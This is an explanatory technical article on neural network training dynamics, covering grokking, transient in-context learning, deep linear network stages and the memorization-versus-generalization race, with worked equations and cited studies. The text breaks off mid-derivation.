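# Fast-learned and asymptotically preferred solutions in neural network training

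## What does it mean to learn one solution first and prefer another in the end?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training searches for weights that give a low training loss, a number that measures how bad the network's answers are on a set of training examples. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which for each example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. The loss is about 0.01 when this probability is 99% and about 0.001 when it is 99.9%, so it can keep falling long after every answer is correct.

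Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. At each step it computes the gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. The rule uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights, so it contains no information about which direction eventually leads to the lowest point.

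Many training runs also use weight decay (or L2 regularization), a penalty proportional to the squared size of the weights. The full training objective is then

$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

and the update becomes $\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$. Every weight shrinks by a constant fraction at each step, and a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it back up.

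A solution (or strategy) is a way of computing the answer that lowers training loss and is carried out by an identifiable part of the network. Most tasks allow more than one. For example, a network trained on sums can store the answer to each sum it has seen, or it can add the numbers. A network can contain two solutions at once, at different strengths.

### Speed and final objective are separate properties

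Take two solutions, A and B, with invented numbers. A brings the loss from 7 to 0.05 within 10,000 steps but can get it no lower. B needs a million steps and can reach 0.001. A is the fast solution: it grows quickest from the starting weights and dominates first. B is the asymptotically preferred solution, the one with the lowest training objective if training continues indefinitely. ("Preferred" is a fact about the objective and implies no wish on the network's part. Nobody trains indefinitely, either, so in practice researchers infer the preference from long runs.)

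Speed and final objective can combine in four ways, with a different history for the solution in each:

| | Lower final objective than its rival | Higher final objective than its rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Grows faster than its rival** | Appears early and stays | Appears early, later gives way |
| **Grows slower than its rival** | Appears late and takes over | Never gets far |

With only two solutions, the two cells on each diagonal of the table describe the same case, once for each solution. Either one solution is both learned faster and preferred in the end, or one is learned faster and the other is preferred. A takeover can happen only in the second case. The crossover time is when the slower solution overtakes the faster one in controlling the output. Transience is when a solution appears and later disappears while training loss keeps falling.

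Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, built a simulation in which they could separately set how fast a solution was learned and how much the training objective favoured it. Gradient descent learned how strongly to weight two lookup tables, one that gave right answers everywhere and one that gave right answers only on the training data. Starting values controlled the speed of learning. A separate setting controlled how much weight penalty each table incurred for a given output, and so which one the objective favoured. When the general table was slower but had a smaller penalty, it started to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then displaced the memorizing table. When it was slower and had a larger penalty, it never grew. When it had a smaller penalty and was equally fast, it was at least as strong as the memorizing table from the beginning,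 so there was no takeover. The researchers present the simulation as a check on the logic and not as a model of any real network, which seems right, since they set the speeds by hand.

### The late solution can be better or worse for the user

Neither property says whether a solution is any good on new data. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, make this explicit in a small descriptive model. Each "pattern" $i$ in a network classifies a training example correctly with a probability that follows an S-shaped curve over time,

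$$p_i(t) = \frac{\gamma_i}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i (t - b_i)}}$$

with its own ceiling $\gamma_i$, speed $\alpha_i$ and midpoint $b_i$. A separate number $g_i$ gives its success rate on unseen examples, and a separate label marks which pattern training ultimately favours. Any mixture of these is possible on paper, and real networks supply cases in both directions.

Grokking is when a network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data, so the late solution is the one the user wants. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Accuracy on the training half came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely rose until about 100,000 steps and came close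 to perfect only near a million.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. The network added numbers by turning each one into a rotation around a circle and combining the rotations. This mechanism developed gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy jumped later, during what they call cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorized answers. Without regularization their networks didn't grok at all, so weight decay seems to produce the final preference for the general solution in that setup. Weight decay can't be the only possible source of that preference, because the network in Power and colleagues' million-step run generalized without it, though they found that it helped generalization more than the other methods they tried.

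Diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, learn in the opposite order. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained them on sets of small grey photographs of faces. The models first learned to produce good faces that were not in the training set. Later they began to produce near-copies of training photographs, and the delay was longer for larger sets. (An output counted as a copy if it was less than a third as far from the nearest training photograph as from the second nearest.) Training loss kept falling while loss on unseen photographs rose. Copying has the lower training loss because the exact minimum of that loss reproduces the training set. A network that is too small for its data cannot represent that minimum, so it never starts copying.

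The diffusion case also fits poorly with defining a solution as the work of an identifiable part. Bonnaire and colleagues describe the early model as a smooth approximation that fits individual photographs only much later. That sounds more like one mechanism getting sharper than one mechanism replacing another. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) argues for this reading in a different setting. It holds that the general solution is approximately the memorizing solution without its higher-degree terms, so a network passes close to the general solution on its way to memorization. On this view, early generalization is just underfitting. The sharpening and replacement readings can predict the same behavior at the same times, but only the replacement reading implies a separate early part that somebody could hope to keep.

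### The Omniglot experiment

An observation about in-context learning (ICL) prompted most of this work. In ICL, a model answers using examples in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, a language model might read a few invented words with their meanings and then use them correctly. The alternative is in-weights learning (IWL), in which the model answers from associations stored in its weights during training.

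*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro et al., 2022) uses a task that permits both. The task is built from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. The network receives eight drawings, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth drawing whose label it has to predict. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight drawings show the same character as the ninth, so the network can find the match and copy its label. Another three all show one different character, so the network can't succeed by repeating the most common label. Every character also keeps the same label throughout training, so the network can instead memorize the labels and ignore the eight examples.

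Chan and colleagues found that bursty data with many characters produced strong in-context learning (ICL). When part of the data was not bursty, some networks drifted from ICL towards in-weights learning (IWL), because ICL cannot answer a sequence that contains no matching example. They saw no decline in ICL on fully bursty data, but they stopped training at 500,000 steps.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, kept going, in most runs to 50 million steps. Their standard network was a 12-layer transformer trained on 1,600 characters, and every training sequence was bursty. They followed the two abilities with separate tests:

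- The ICL test shows four drawings each of two characters and labels them 0 and 1 at random, afresh for each sequence. Stored labels are useless, and guessing gets 50%.
- The IWL test keeps the training labels but leaves the character in question out of the eight examples, so there is nothing to copy. Guessing gets 1 in 1,600.

ICL accuracy rose, peaked some time after the point where the earlier study had ended, and then declined, while IWL accuracy rose slowly. Training loss fell the whole time, so a developer could not have told from the loss curve that ICL was disappearing. ICL declined even though it was sufficient to solve every training sequence in this run. Repeated sequences don't explain the result, because the network saw only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{27}$ possible sequences, although individual drawings did recur.

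The effect survived most changes of setting, but its timing did not stay put:

- Depth made no consistent difference. An 18-layer network reached a lower ICL peak than the 12-layer one, and ICL declined at a similar rate across depths.
- More characters gave a higher peak and a slower decline. More drawings per character, from 10 up to 20, also raised the peak but made the decline steeper. With the total held at 256,000 drawings, 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each preserved ICL much better than 1,600 characters with 160 each.
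- Skewed frequencies, where a few characters are common and most are rare, delayed the peak considerably and flattened the decline when the skew was moderate (frequency proportional to one over rank). With a stronger skew (one over rank squared) ICL never appeared.

Natural language has a large vocabulary and roughly moderate skew in its word frequencies, which the paper suggests may be why nobody had reported the fading in large language models. When the drawings were replaced with word representations from the LLaMA language models, ICL still faded in the cases where it emerged, sooner and from a lower peak. Weight decay was the only change that seemed to stop the fading altogether, at least for as long as the models were trained.

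Two random seeds per setting is a small sample, but Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, repeated the basic setup with four seeds, 40 million steps and no weight decay, and found the same early rise and gradual decline in ICL. Their results somewhat complicate the finding on depth, because a 4-layer network kept more of its ICL than a 12-layer one and was worse at IWL.

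Both solutions get every training answer right, but Singh and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that IWL has the lower final loss because matching is never quite exact. Two people's drawings of the same character differ, and attention, the operation transformers use to find the match, spreads some weight over the wrong examples. This leaves a little loss, which a stored label can remove.

That conjecture can be tested by removing ICL's disadvantage. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* by making the matching drawings identical to the one in question. ICL then emerged and stayed in a small network, and it showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer network. This experiment deliberately creates the case in the top-left cell of the table. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024)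 also concludes that ICL should fade when it ends up worse than IWL. It reports a synthetic task on which ICL did not fade even though the network could learn the task perfectly in its weights.

### Finding out which solution is in control

Both solutions give the same answers on the training data, so training accuracy doesn't show which one the network used. The ICL and IWL tests are more informative because each measures whether the network has one of the two abilities. But a network can have both, and these tests don't measure which one determines its output when they conflict.

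Inputs on which the solutions give different answers can show which one a network is using. Suppose character X always had label 23 in training and character Y had 24. A test sequence can include examples that pair X with 24 and Y with 23, then end with X for the network to label. The network will answer 24 if it copies from the examples and 23 if it relies on stored labels. In 2023 Singh and colleagues tried this on networks with a fixed, pretrained image encoder. With 1,600 characters, the networks never gave the copied answer more than half the time, even though the ordinary test detected in-context learning (ICL). With 12,800 characters, they did so for a while, and the later decline in copying appeared on the swapped labels before it appeared on the ordinary ICL test.

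The 2025 experiments used the swap to measure when a two-layer network began and finished moving from one solution to the other. Both solutions were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the network went from following the examples in the swapped sequences to following its stored labels. The point where the score passes 50% is a workable measure of the crossover time.

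In grokking, the held-out equations distinguish a memorized table from a general rule, because the two give different answers on them. For a diffusion model, the corresponding check is to measure how far each generated image is from its nearest neighbours in the training set.

A test of this kind can only distinguish between solutions its designers had in mind. In the 2025 network, ICL gave way to a hybrid solution that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The network recalls the stored label but can output it only if that label appears among the examples, as it always does during training. Pure IWL could not have replaced ICL, because accuracy on the pure IWL test barely rose above chance at any stage. Singh and colleagues found the hybrid because they had added a test in which the right label was present but attached to the wrong drawing, and the final network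 almost always answered it correctly.

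## Why are some solutions learned faster than others?

The swapped-label test can show when one solution takes over from another, but not why one was learned faster to begin with. The simplest network for which this question has an exact answer is a deep linear network. It has two or more layers of weights with no nonlinear step between them, so it can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, however many layers it has. Its training is still nonlinear, because the layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) worked out the whole course of that training in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

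### Strong patterns in the data come first

Suppose a network has to list the properties of a canary, a robin, a salmon and a trout, given only the animal's label. All four animals can move, the two birds can fly, the two fish can swim, and each animal has one property of its own, which makes seven properties in total.

This table of animals and properties splits into four input-output modes. Each mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and has a strength $s$, which is a singular value of the input-output correlation matrix. The strongest mode, with $s = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$, describes the average animal. The next, with $s = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$, separates birds from fish. The two weakest modes, both with $s = 1$, separate the canary from the robin and the salmon from the trout.

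In a network with two layers of weights, let $a$ be the weight from a mode's input pattern into the hidden layer and $b$ the weight from the hidden layer to its output pattern. The network then carries the mode with strength $u = ab$, and the loss from that mode is $\tfrac12(s - ab)^2$. Gradient descent in very small steps gives

$$\tau \frac{da}{dt} = b(s - ab), \qquad \tau \frac{db}{dt} = a(s - ab)$$

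where $\tau$ is one over the step size. Each weight grows in proportion to the other one. If both are tiny, changing either hardly changes the output, so the gradient is small even though the error is large. Weights that start small also stay roughly equal. Setting $a = b$ and applying the product rule to $u$ gives

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s - u)$$

The factor $s - u$ is the remaining error, and the factor $u$ causes the delay. At first $u$ grows exponentially at a rate of $2s/\tau$, so a modest difference in $s$ soon becomes a large difference in $u$. Growth slows again as $u$ approaches $s$. The result is an S-shaped curve:

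$$u(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/u_0}$$

The time to get from a starting strength $u_0$ to a later strength $u_f$ is

$$t = \frac{\tau}{2s} \ln \frac{u_f(s - u_0)}{u_0(s - u_f)}$$

If two modes both start at $u_0 = 0.001$, one with $s = 4$ reaches 90% of its final value in about $1.3\tau$, and one with $s = 1$ takes about $4.6\tau$. When the strong mode reaches 90%, the weak one is at about 1.4% of its own final value. The summed squared error has by then dropped from 17 to about 1.1, and it levels off a little below 1 until the weak mode starts to grow quickly. The loss therefore falls steeply, plateaus and falls again, even though the data and step size stay the same. In the animal example, the network learns about the average animal by $1.9\tau$, about birds and fish by $2.8\tau$ and about individual animals by $4.6\tau$.

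The exact solution assumes that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equally variable. It also assumes that the starting weights keep the modes separate in the hidden layer, so that they don't compete for the same hidden units. Random starting weights don't keep the modes separate, so Saxe and colleagues checked the formula against simulations on 32 items with 1,000 tree-structured properties. The curves for a linear network with small random starting weights followed the formula fairly closely, as did those for a network with a nonlinear hidden layer. Saxe and colleagues warn that the match for the nonlinear network probably depends on the problem and should get worse as the weights grow and the nonlinearity starts to matter.

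The equations also leave out the noise from training on random batches of data. This omission seems harmless, because Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that such noise does not fundamentally change the sequence of stages.

### Small starting weights and extra layers sharpen the stages

A smaller starting strength makes every mode wait longer, and weak modes wait longest. The rise itself takes as long as before. Going from 10% to 90% takes about $2.2\tau/s$ whatever the value of $u_0$. The formula gives these times for the same two modes:

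| Starting strength $u_0$ | Mode with $s=4$ reaches 90% | Mode with $s=1$ reaches 90% | Level of the weak mode when the strong one reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $0.7\tau$ | $2.2\tau$ | 32% |
| 0.001 | $1.3\tau$ | $4.6\tau$ | 1.4% |
| 0.000001 | $2.2\tau$ | $8.0\tau$ | 0.008% |

The two modes largely rise together in the top row but at separate times in the bottom row. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes how, in the limit of very small starting weights, the network stays at each plateau for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over the weights' starting size, then moves to the next plateau in a time that does not depend on that size. Each plateau is a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but can still decrease in some direction.

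The number of layers matters too. With $N$ layers of weights, the growth equation becomes

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = N u^{2 - 2/N}(s - u)$$

With one layer ($N = 1$), the factor of $u$ disappears. All modes approach their final values at the same relative rate and reach 90% at about $2.3\tau$, so they aren't learned in stages. $N = 2$ gives the equation above. With $N = 3$, the factor is $u^{4/3}$, much smaller than $u$ when $u$ is near zero, and the initial wait is roughly $\tau u_0^{-1/3}/s$. Making the starting strength a thousand times smaller adds about $3.5\tau/s$ to the wait with two layers, but multiplies the wait by ten with three.

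In *The Implicit Bias of Depth*, Gissin, Shalev-Shwartz and Daniely (2019) asked how small the starting weights must be for a network to learn two modes one after the other. Their bounds can be applied to a hard case, in which one mode is only 10% stronger than the other and must reach 90% before the other reaches 10%. If the weaker mode's final strength is 1, each weight in a two-layer model must start below about 0.00001. With three layers, the limit is between 0.005 and 0.05, much closer to the weights people actually use. As the two modes get closer in strength, the required starting strength shrinks exponentially in a two-layer model but only polynomially in a deeper one. These results are for an idealized model with one weight per mode in each layer, though they also saw modes learned one at a time in several larger linear networks and in a simple quadratic one.

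How much of this carries over to nonlinear networks? Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derived the length of the first plateau for networks with smooth nonlinearities. If the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at ordinary size, the wait grows as

- a constant for $r = 1$,
- $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r = 2$,
- $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for $r \geq 3$.

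The waiting time follows the same logarithm and power law as in the linear case, except that the exponent depends on the number of layers with small weights rather than total depth. The waiting time is also inversely proportional to the linear correlation between inputs and target, which must be nonzero.

Rawal and DeWeese found that when the network has a single output number, all the features in the target leave the first plateau together, in fixed proportions, so a target made of several features won't necessarily produce a staircase of separate stages. A linear network with a single output also has only one mode. Their result covers only the departure from the first plateau. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody had yet proved that deeper networks move from saddle to saddle throughout training.

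Slow modes can make a network look less capable than it is. *The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (Brandon, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) studied generative models whose output lacked some of the clusters in the data. Under flow matching, a linear model learned the clusters in sequence, taking longer the smaller the cluster, so the missing clusters had not been learned yet. Under a different training objective, some runs settled permanently in a state with clusters missing. The generated samples could look alike in both cases.

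### Pathways that serve more of the data learn faster

A linear network can't contain two really different ways of doing a task. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) overcomes this limitation by adding gates that turn parts of the network on or off depending on the input. The parts left on for a given input form a linear pathway, and the earlier equations apply to each pathway with the data that pass through it.

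Gates make the network as a whole nonlinear, so it can compute functions that no linear network can, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. On that task, a gated network with four pathways, one for each combination of inputs, had nearly the same learning curve as a standard network of ReLU units (which output zero whenever their input is negative).

In this model, a pathway learns faster if its data have strong input-output correlations, as before, and if more tasks share its weights. Each task adds its own term to the gradient, so a weight matrix used by ten tasks that agree gets ten gradient terms pointing in the same direction.

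The main example is a routing problem. There are $M$ places where an item can come in and $M$ places where its properties can go out, which makes $M^2$ routes, and the mapping from item to properties is the same on all of them. The network could build a separate hidden pathway for each route or send everything through a shared one. Both solutions reach zero training error. If $P$ routes pass through a given hidden pathway and training covers all the routes, the dynamics are

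$$\tau \frac{dB_1}{dt} = \frac{\sqrt{P}}{M^2} B_1 B_2 E, \qquad \tau \frac{dB_2}{dt} = \frac{P}{M^2} B_1^2 E$$

where $B_1$ is the strength of a mode in the input and output layers, $B_2$ its strength in the hidden layer, and $E$ the remaining error. With $M = 10$, a dedicated pathway has $P = 1$ and both coefficients are 0.01. A fully shared pathway has $P = 100$ and coefficients of 0.1 and 1. At equal weights and equal error, the shared pathway's outer layers therefore grow 10 times faster and its hidden layer 100 times faster.

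When a network contains both kinds of pathway, the shared one removes most of the error first, leaving little for the dedicated ones to learn from. The shared solution also works on routes the network has never seen. In simulations with $M = 10$, shared pathways began to dominate reliably when training covered about 40% of the routes. With fewer routes, their speed advantage was smaller and errors on unseen routes were large. Versions of the task with photographs and handwritten digits also needed about 40%, including the larger one, which had 10,000 routes.

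Which solution a network learns fastest also depends on the size of its starting weights. Networks that started with large weights fitted the routes they were trained on without forming a shared representation, and they failed on the other routes.

The general solution is learned faster here because every training example contributes to it, while each dedicated pathway learns from only a fraction of the data. Grokking networks, by contrast, memorize first, so a theory of learning speed has to consider how much training signal the data provide for each solution, rather than assume a general preference for simple or complicated solutions.

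A major assumption in Saxe and colleagues' analysis is that the gates are fixed in advance for every input, whereas an ordinary network has to learn its own. Their exact reduction also requires the data on different pathways to share the same underlying modes, and the weights to align with those modes.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, partly addressed the first problem by looking for gates that reproduce the behavior of a given ReLU network. In one of their tasks, four points form the "exactly one" pattern in two dimensions, and a third dimension separates the classes by a margin of $2\Delta$, so a flat boundary works whenever $\Delta$ is above zero. A gated network with two pathways uses the margin, and one with four pathways uses the pattern. The ReLU network closely followed whichever of the two learned faster. It learned the flat boundary when $\Delta$ was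 above $\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$ and the nonlinear one when $\Delta$ was below that, even though a flat boundary would still have been enough. The example is tiny, but it is a fairly clean case of learning speed determining which of two solutions a network learns when both fit the data.

### Features early, noise late

Another kind of separation appears when the training answers contain noise. A network can reduce its loss by learning the real pattern and can reduce it further by fitting the noise. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, worked out when each happens in a network with $m$ hidden neurons:

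$$f(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(\langle w_i, x\rangle)$$

The inputs are random points in $d$ dimensions. The target depends on only one direction in that space, plus noise. There are $n$ training examples, which the network uses over and over. If the output weights $a_i$ start at a size that does not depend on $m$, training goes through three phases:

1. In a time that does not grow with $m$, the hidden neurons turn towards the relevant direction. Training error and test error fall together.
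2. For a long stretch after that, training error falls slowly and test error stays about the same.
3. At times of order $m$, the network fits the noise. Training error goes to zero and test error rises. The hidden neurons also turn away from the direction they had found, until their alignment with it is only about $1/\sqrt{m}$. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning.

The delay is long because the output weights grow slowly. A single neuron can correlate with pure noise only weakly, at about $\sqrt{d/n}$. When $n$ grows in proportion to $md$, as it does here, this correlation is about $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the output weights must grow to about $\sqrt{m}$ before the network can reproduce the noise. They move away from their early values at a rate of only about $1/m$. The rest of the network adjusts quickly to their current size, so it adds little to the delay.

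If the output weights start at order $\sqrt{m}$, the network already has enough capacity to fit noise and skips some or all of the feature learning. The starting size of the weights therefore affects how sharp the stages are and can also determine whether the good early phase happens at all.

The calculation implies that larger networks start to overfit later, but it holds $n/(md)$ fixed, so a network that is ten times as wide also gets ten times as many examples. It doesn't show what happens when someone widens a network and keeps the same dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues derived a similar split between early generalization and late memorization for simplified diffusion models with fixed random features.

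Most of the argument is physics-style calculation rather than proof. Montanari and Urbani replace the network's errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same averages and correlations, then study the resulting equations for large $m$. Their results agree well with simulations of actual two-layer networks. They prove only a weaker result, that the gap between training and test error stays small for times much shorter than $m^{1/4}$. For $m = 10{,}000$, $m^{1/4}$ is 10, while they calculate that overfitting occurs at a time of order 10,000. They also say that they can't determine from their numerical solutions exactly how the length of the unlearning phase scales with width.

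### A network can lose a feature without overfitting

Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, show that a network can unlearn a feature without overfitting, so the noise may not be the cause. They use nearly the same network and target but train on fresh examples at every step, so there is no fixed training set to memorize.

In the limit of a very wide network, two numbers describe the whole of training. One is $R$, the alignment of the hidden neurons with the relevant direction. The other is $a$, the size of the output weights. The target and each neuron's response can both be split into a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, with coefficients $c_{\star,k}$ for the target and $c_k$ for the neuron. Apart from the noise, the equations for $R$ and $a$ amount to descent on

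$$\tfrac12 \sum_{k \geq 1} k!\,\bigl(c_{\star,k} - a\,c_k R^k\bigr)^2$$

At the start, $R$ is zero, so the gradient for $a$ is also zero and only $R$ moves. $R$ rises quickly until it balances with the current value of $a$. Then $a$ drifts slowly, and $R$ follows along the curve of balance points. The direction of this drift determines whether the network keeps the feature.

The formula also shows why losing the feature can lower the loss. Suppose the neurons have a linear and a quadratic part, both with coefficient 1, and the target has no quadratic part. With $R = 0.5$ and $a = 2$, the network's linear part is $aR = 1$ and its unwanted quadratic part is $aR^2 = 0.5$. With $R = 0.1$ and $a = 10$, the linear part is still 1, but the quadratic part is only 0.1. Turning the neurons away from the feature while increasing the output weights therefore shrinks the quadratic part without changing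 the linear part. In the end, $R$ goes to zero, $a$ grows without limit, and the network computes only the linear part of the target.

Imai and colleagues prove that this happens under two main conditions. The neurons must have low-order curvature that the target lacks or has with the opposite sign, and the output weights must start large enough. The decline is slow in the cases they simulated, with $R$ falling as time to the power $-1/3$ or $-1/4$, depending on which parts are mismatched. At $-1/4$, the alignment falls to a tenth of its value when training time increases 10,000-fold.

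Loss keeps falling while the feature disappears, as it did while in-context learning faded in the Omniglot experiments. But the late state here need not be the asymptotically preferred solution, because a solution can appear late and last without having the lowest available loss. For one simulated target, in which only the quadratic part has the wrong sign, the formula above implies that a fully aligned network would have about one-nineteenth of the noise-free loss at which an unlearning run settles. With large starting output weights, training still drifts to the higher-loss state because each small step on that path lowers the loss.

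The proof assumes the gap between fast and slow movement. Imai and colleagues see this gap in numerical solutions and can justify it when $R$ is small, but not in general. They also ran ordinary training on networks with 500 and 1,000 hidden neurons for up to 10,000 steps. Alignment again fell and output weights grew, though the results deviated visibly from the infinite-width theory.

### Different speeds produce stages, not replacement

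In both unlearning results, an early feature declines, but the same neurons carry the early and late behavior, so neither result describes one part of a network taking over from another. The linear models do have separate parts, but in the basic version each of these modes rises towards its final strength and stays there. The modes are also parts of one solution, not competing solutions. For example, a network that learns to tell birds from fish still needs what it learned about the average animal.

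In the linear model, a mode's strength $s$ determines both how fast it is learned and how much loss it can remove, which is $s^2/2$. A slower mode therefore never removes more loss than a faster one. This holds even when the hidden layer is too narrow to learn all the modes, because the only stable outcome is then the one with the strongest modes, which are also learned first.

Rival pathways that share one error come closer to a real contest. Give two pathways the same target $s$ but different speeds $k_1$ and $k_2$:

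$$\tau \frac{du_i}{dt} = 2k_i u_i (s - u_1 - u_2)$$

If $s = 1$, both pathways start at 0.001, and the first learns twice as fast, the first ends up with about 97% of the output, roughly thirty times the second's share. But the same error term drives both pathways, so neither shrinks while error remains, and both stop changing once it is gone. If the faster pathway could reach only part of the target, the slower one would supply the rest without changing the faster one. The slower pathway can replace the faster one only if something keeps shrinking the faster one, as weight decay can.

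## What happens when memorizing and generalizing parts race?

Memorization and in-context learning (ICL) grow in different ways, unlike two rival pathways in a linear network, which follow the same growth equation at different speeds. A network starts to memorize from the first training step, whereas ICL stays near zero for a long time and then appears suddenly. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, built a model of this race simple enough to solve approximately by hand. Its main prediction is about how many different items the training data must contain before a network learns to use its context instead of memorizing.

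### A small task with two solutions

The training data consist of $K$ items, each a list of 63 random numbers with a random but fixed label, either +1 or −1. A training sequence shows $N$ of these items with their labels and then repeats one of them, the target, without its label, which the network has to predict. As in the Omniglot task, either ICL or in-weights learning (IWL) can solve this task. Sequences of entirely new items test ICL, and sequences of familiar items with no labeled copy of the target test IWL. Guessing gets 50% on both tests.

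Unlike in most of the Omniglot experiments, the copy in the context is exact, so ICL loses nothing to imperfect matching. (ICL can still fade late in training here, but only when weight decay is stronger on the attention weights than on the rest of the network.)

The network is a transformer with a single attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of ordinary layers without attention. The attention layer compares the target with every item in the sequence and gives each item a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then passes the items' labels, scaled by these weights, to the MLP along with the target item itself. The MLP has three layers of 512 ReLU units each.

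With $N = 100$, networks trained on far fewer than about 10,000 items memorized the labels and never acquired ICL, while those trained on far more acquired ICL and showed no memorization. The transition was sharp, and near the threshold, $K^*$, some networks memorized and others acquired ICL.

Nguyen and Reddy's model suggests that the network finds another solution because of speed, rather than because it runs out of room to store labels, which was the explanation they set out to test.

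### Reducing the network to a memorizer and two numbers

The model rests on two simplifying assumptions. One is that the two solutions occupy separate parts of the network. The MLP does all the memorizing and looks only at the target item. The attention layer does all the in-context learning and looks only at the context. Each part produces a score, and the network adds the two scores:

$$z = z_{\text{MLP}} + z_{\text{ATT}}, \qquad P(\text{label} = +1) = \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

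This is plausible because the network can recall a stored label from the target item alone and copy a label from the attention output alone.

The other assumption is that two numbers, $\beta$ and $w$, capture nearly everything that happens in the attention layer as it learns. Its weight matrices have thousands of entries, but the model reduces them to

$$z_{\text{ATT}} = w \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta x_j \cdot x_{\text{target}}}}{\sum_k e^{\beta x_k \cdot x_{\text{target}}}}\, \ell_j$$

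where $x_j$ is an item in the context and $\ell_j$ its label. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly attention favours items similar to the target. The number $w$ sets how strongly the labels that attention reads affect the answer. ICL requires both to be large.

If the items are long enough lists of random numbers, the target has a similarity of 1 with its own copy and 0 with everything else. The copy's share of attention is then $e^\beta/(e^\beta + N - 1)$. With $N = 100$, this is 1% at $\beta = 0$, 60% at $\beta = 5$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 10$.

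The actual items have only 63 numbers, so similarities between different items vary around zero by about 0.13. The closest of 99 wrong items typically scores about 0.3, which is well below 1, but the approximation must eventually fail if $N$ grows while item length stays fixed. The calculation also assumes that the context contains only one copy of the target, which is reasonable when $K$ is much larger than $N$. With 10,000 items and a context of 100, a second copy appears about 1% of the time.

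Nguyen and Reddy trained this reduced model the same way as the transformer, and it reproduced both the sharp threshold and the sudden appearance of ICL. They guessed the model's form from what the task requires and stress that they did not derive it from the transformer's equations, so it can be justified only by its predictions.

### Why in-context learning arrives abruptly

Near the start of training, the copy of the target gets about $e^\beta/N$ of the attention. The other labels in the context are coin flips, so they cancel on average. Attention therefore pushes the answer in the right direction by $w e^\beta/N$ on average, with variance $w^2/N$.

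Adding a small push to the MLP's score changes the loss in proportion to the push and adds a smaller penalty for its randomness. The result is

$$L \approx L_{\text{MLP}} - \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^\beta w - \frac{c_2 w^2}{2}\right)$$

Here $L_{\text{MLP}}$ is the loss the MLP would have by itself. The factor $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 1/2 and falls towards zero as the MLP memorizes. The factor $c_2$ is 1 minus the ratio of that probability's mean square to $c_1$, and it rises from about 1/2 towards 1.

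Gradient descent on this loss gives the growth equations:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^\beta - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\, w e^\beta$$

If $w$ starts at zero, $\beta$ has no gradient at first, because finding the matching example is useless while the output does not depend on its label. But $w$ can grow immediately. The target's own label is one of the hundred in the context, so the majority label is correct about 54% of the time, and this weak signal raises $w$. A positive $w$ makes it useful to find the matching example, which raises $\beta$, and a larger $\beta$ makes both grow faster.

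The feedback resembles that between the two layers of a linear network, but here the growth rates contain $e^\beta$, so growth is explosive in the last stage.

The equations have no exact solution, but while $w$ is small the term $c_2 w$ matters little. Without that term, dividing one equation by the other gives $w\,dw = d\beta$. Starting from $w = 0$ and $\beta = \beta_0$, this means that

$$w = \sqrt{2(\beta - \beta_0)}, \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{c_1}{N}\sqrt{2(\beta - \beta_0)}\;e^\beta$$

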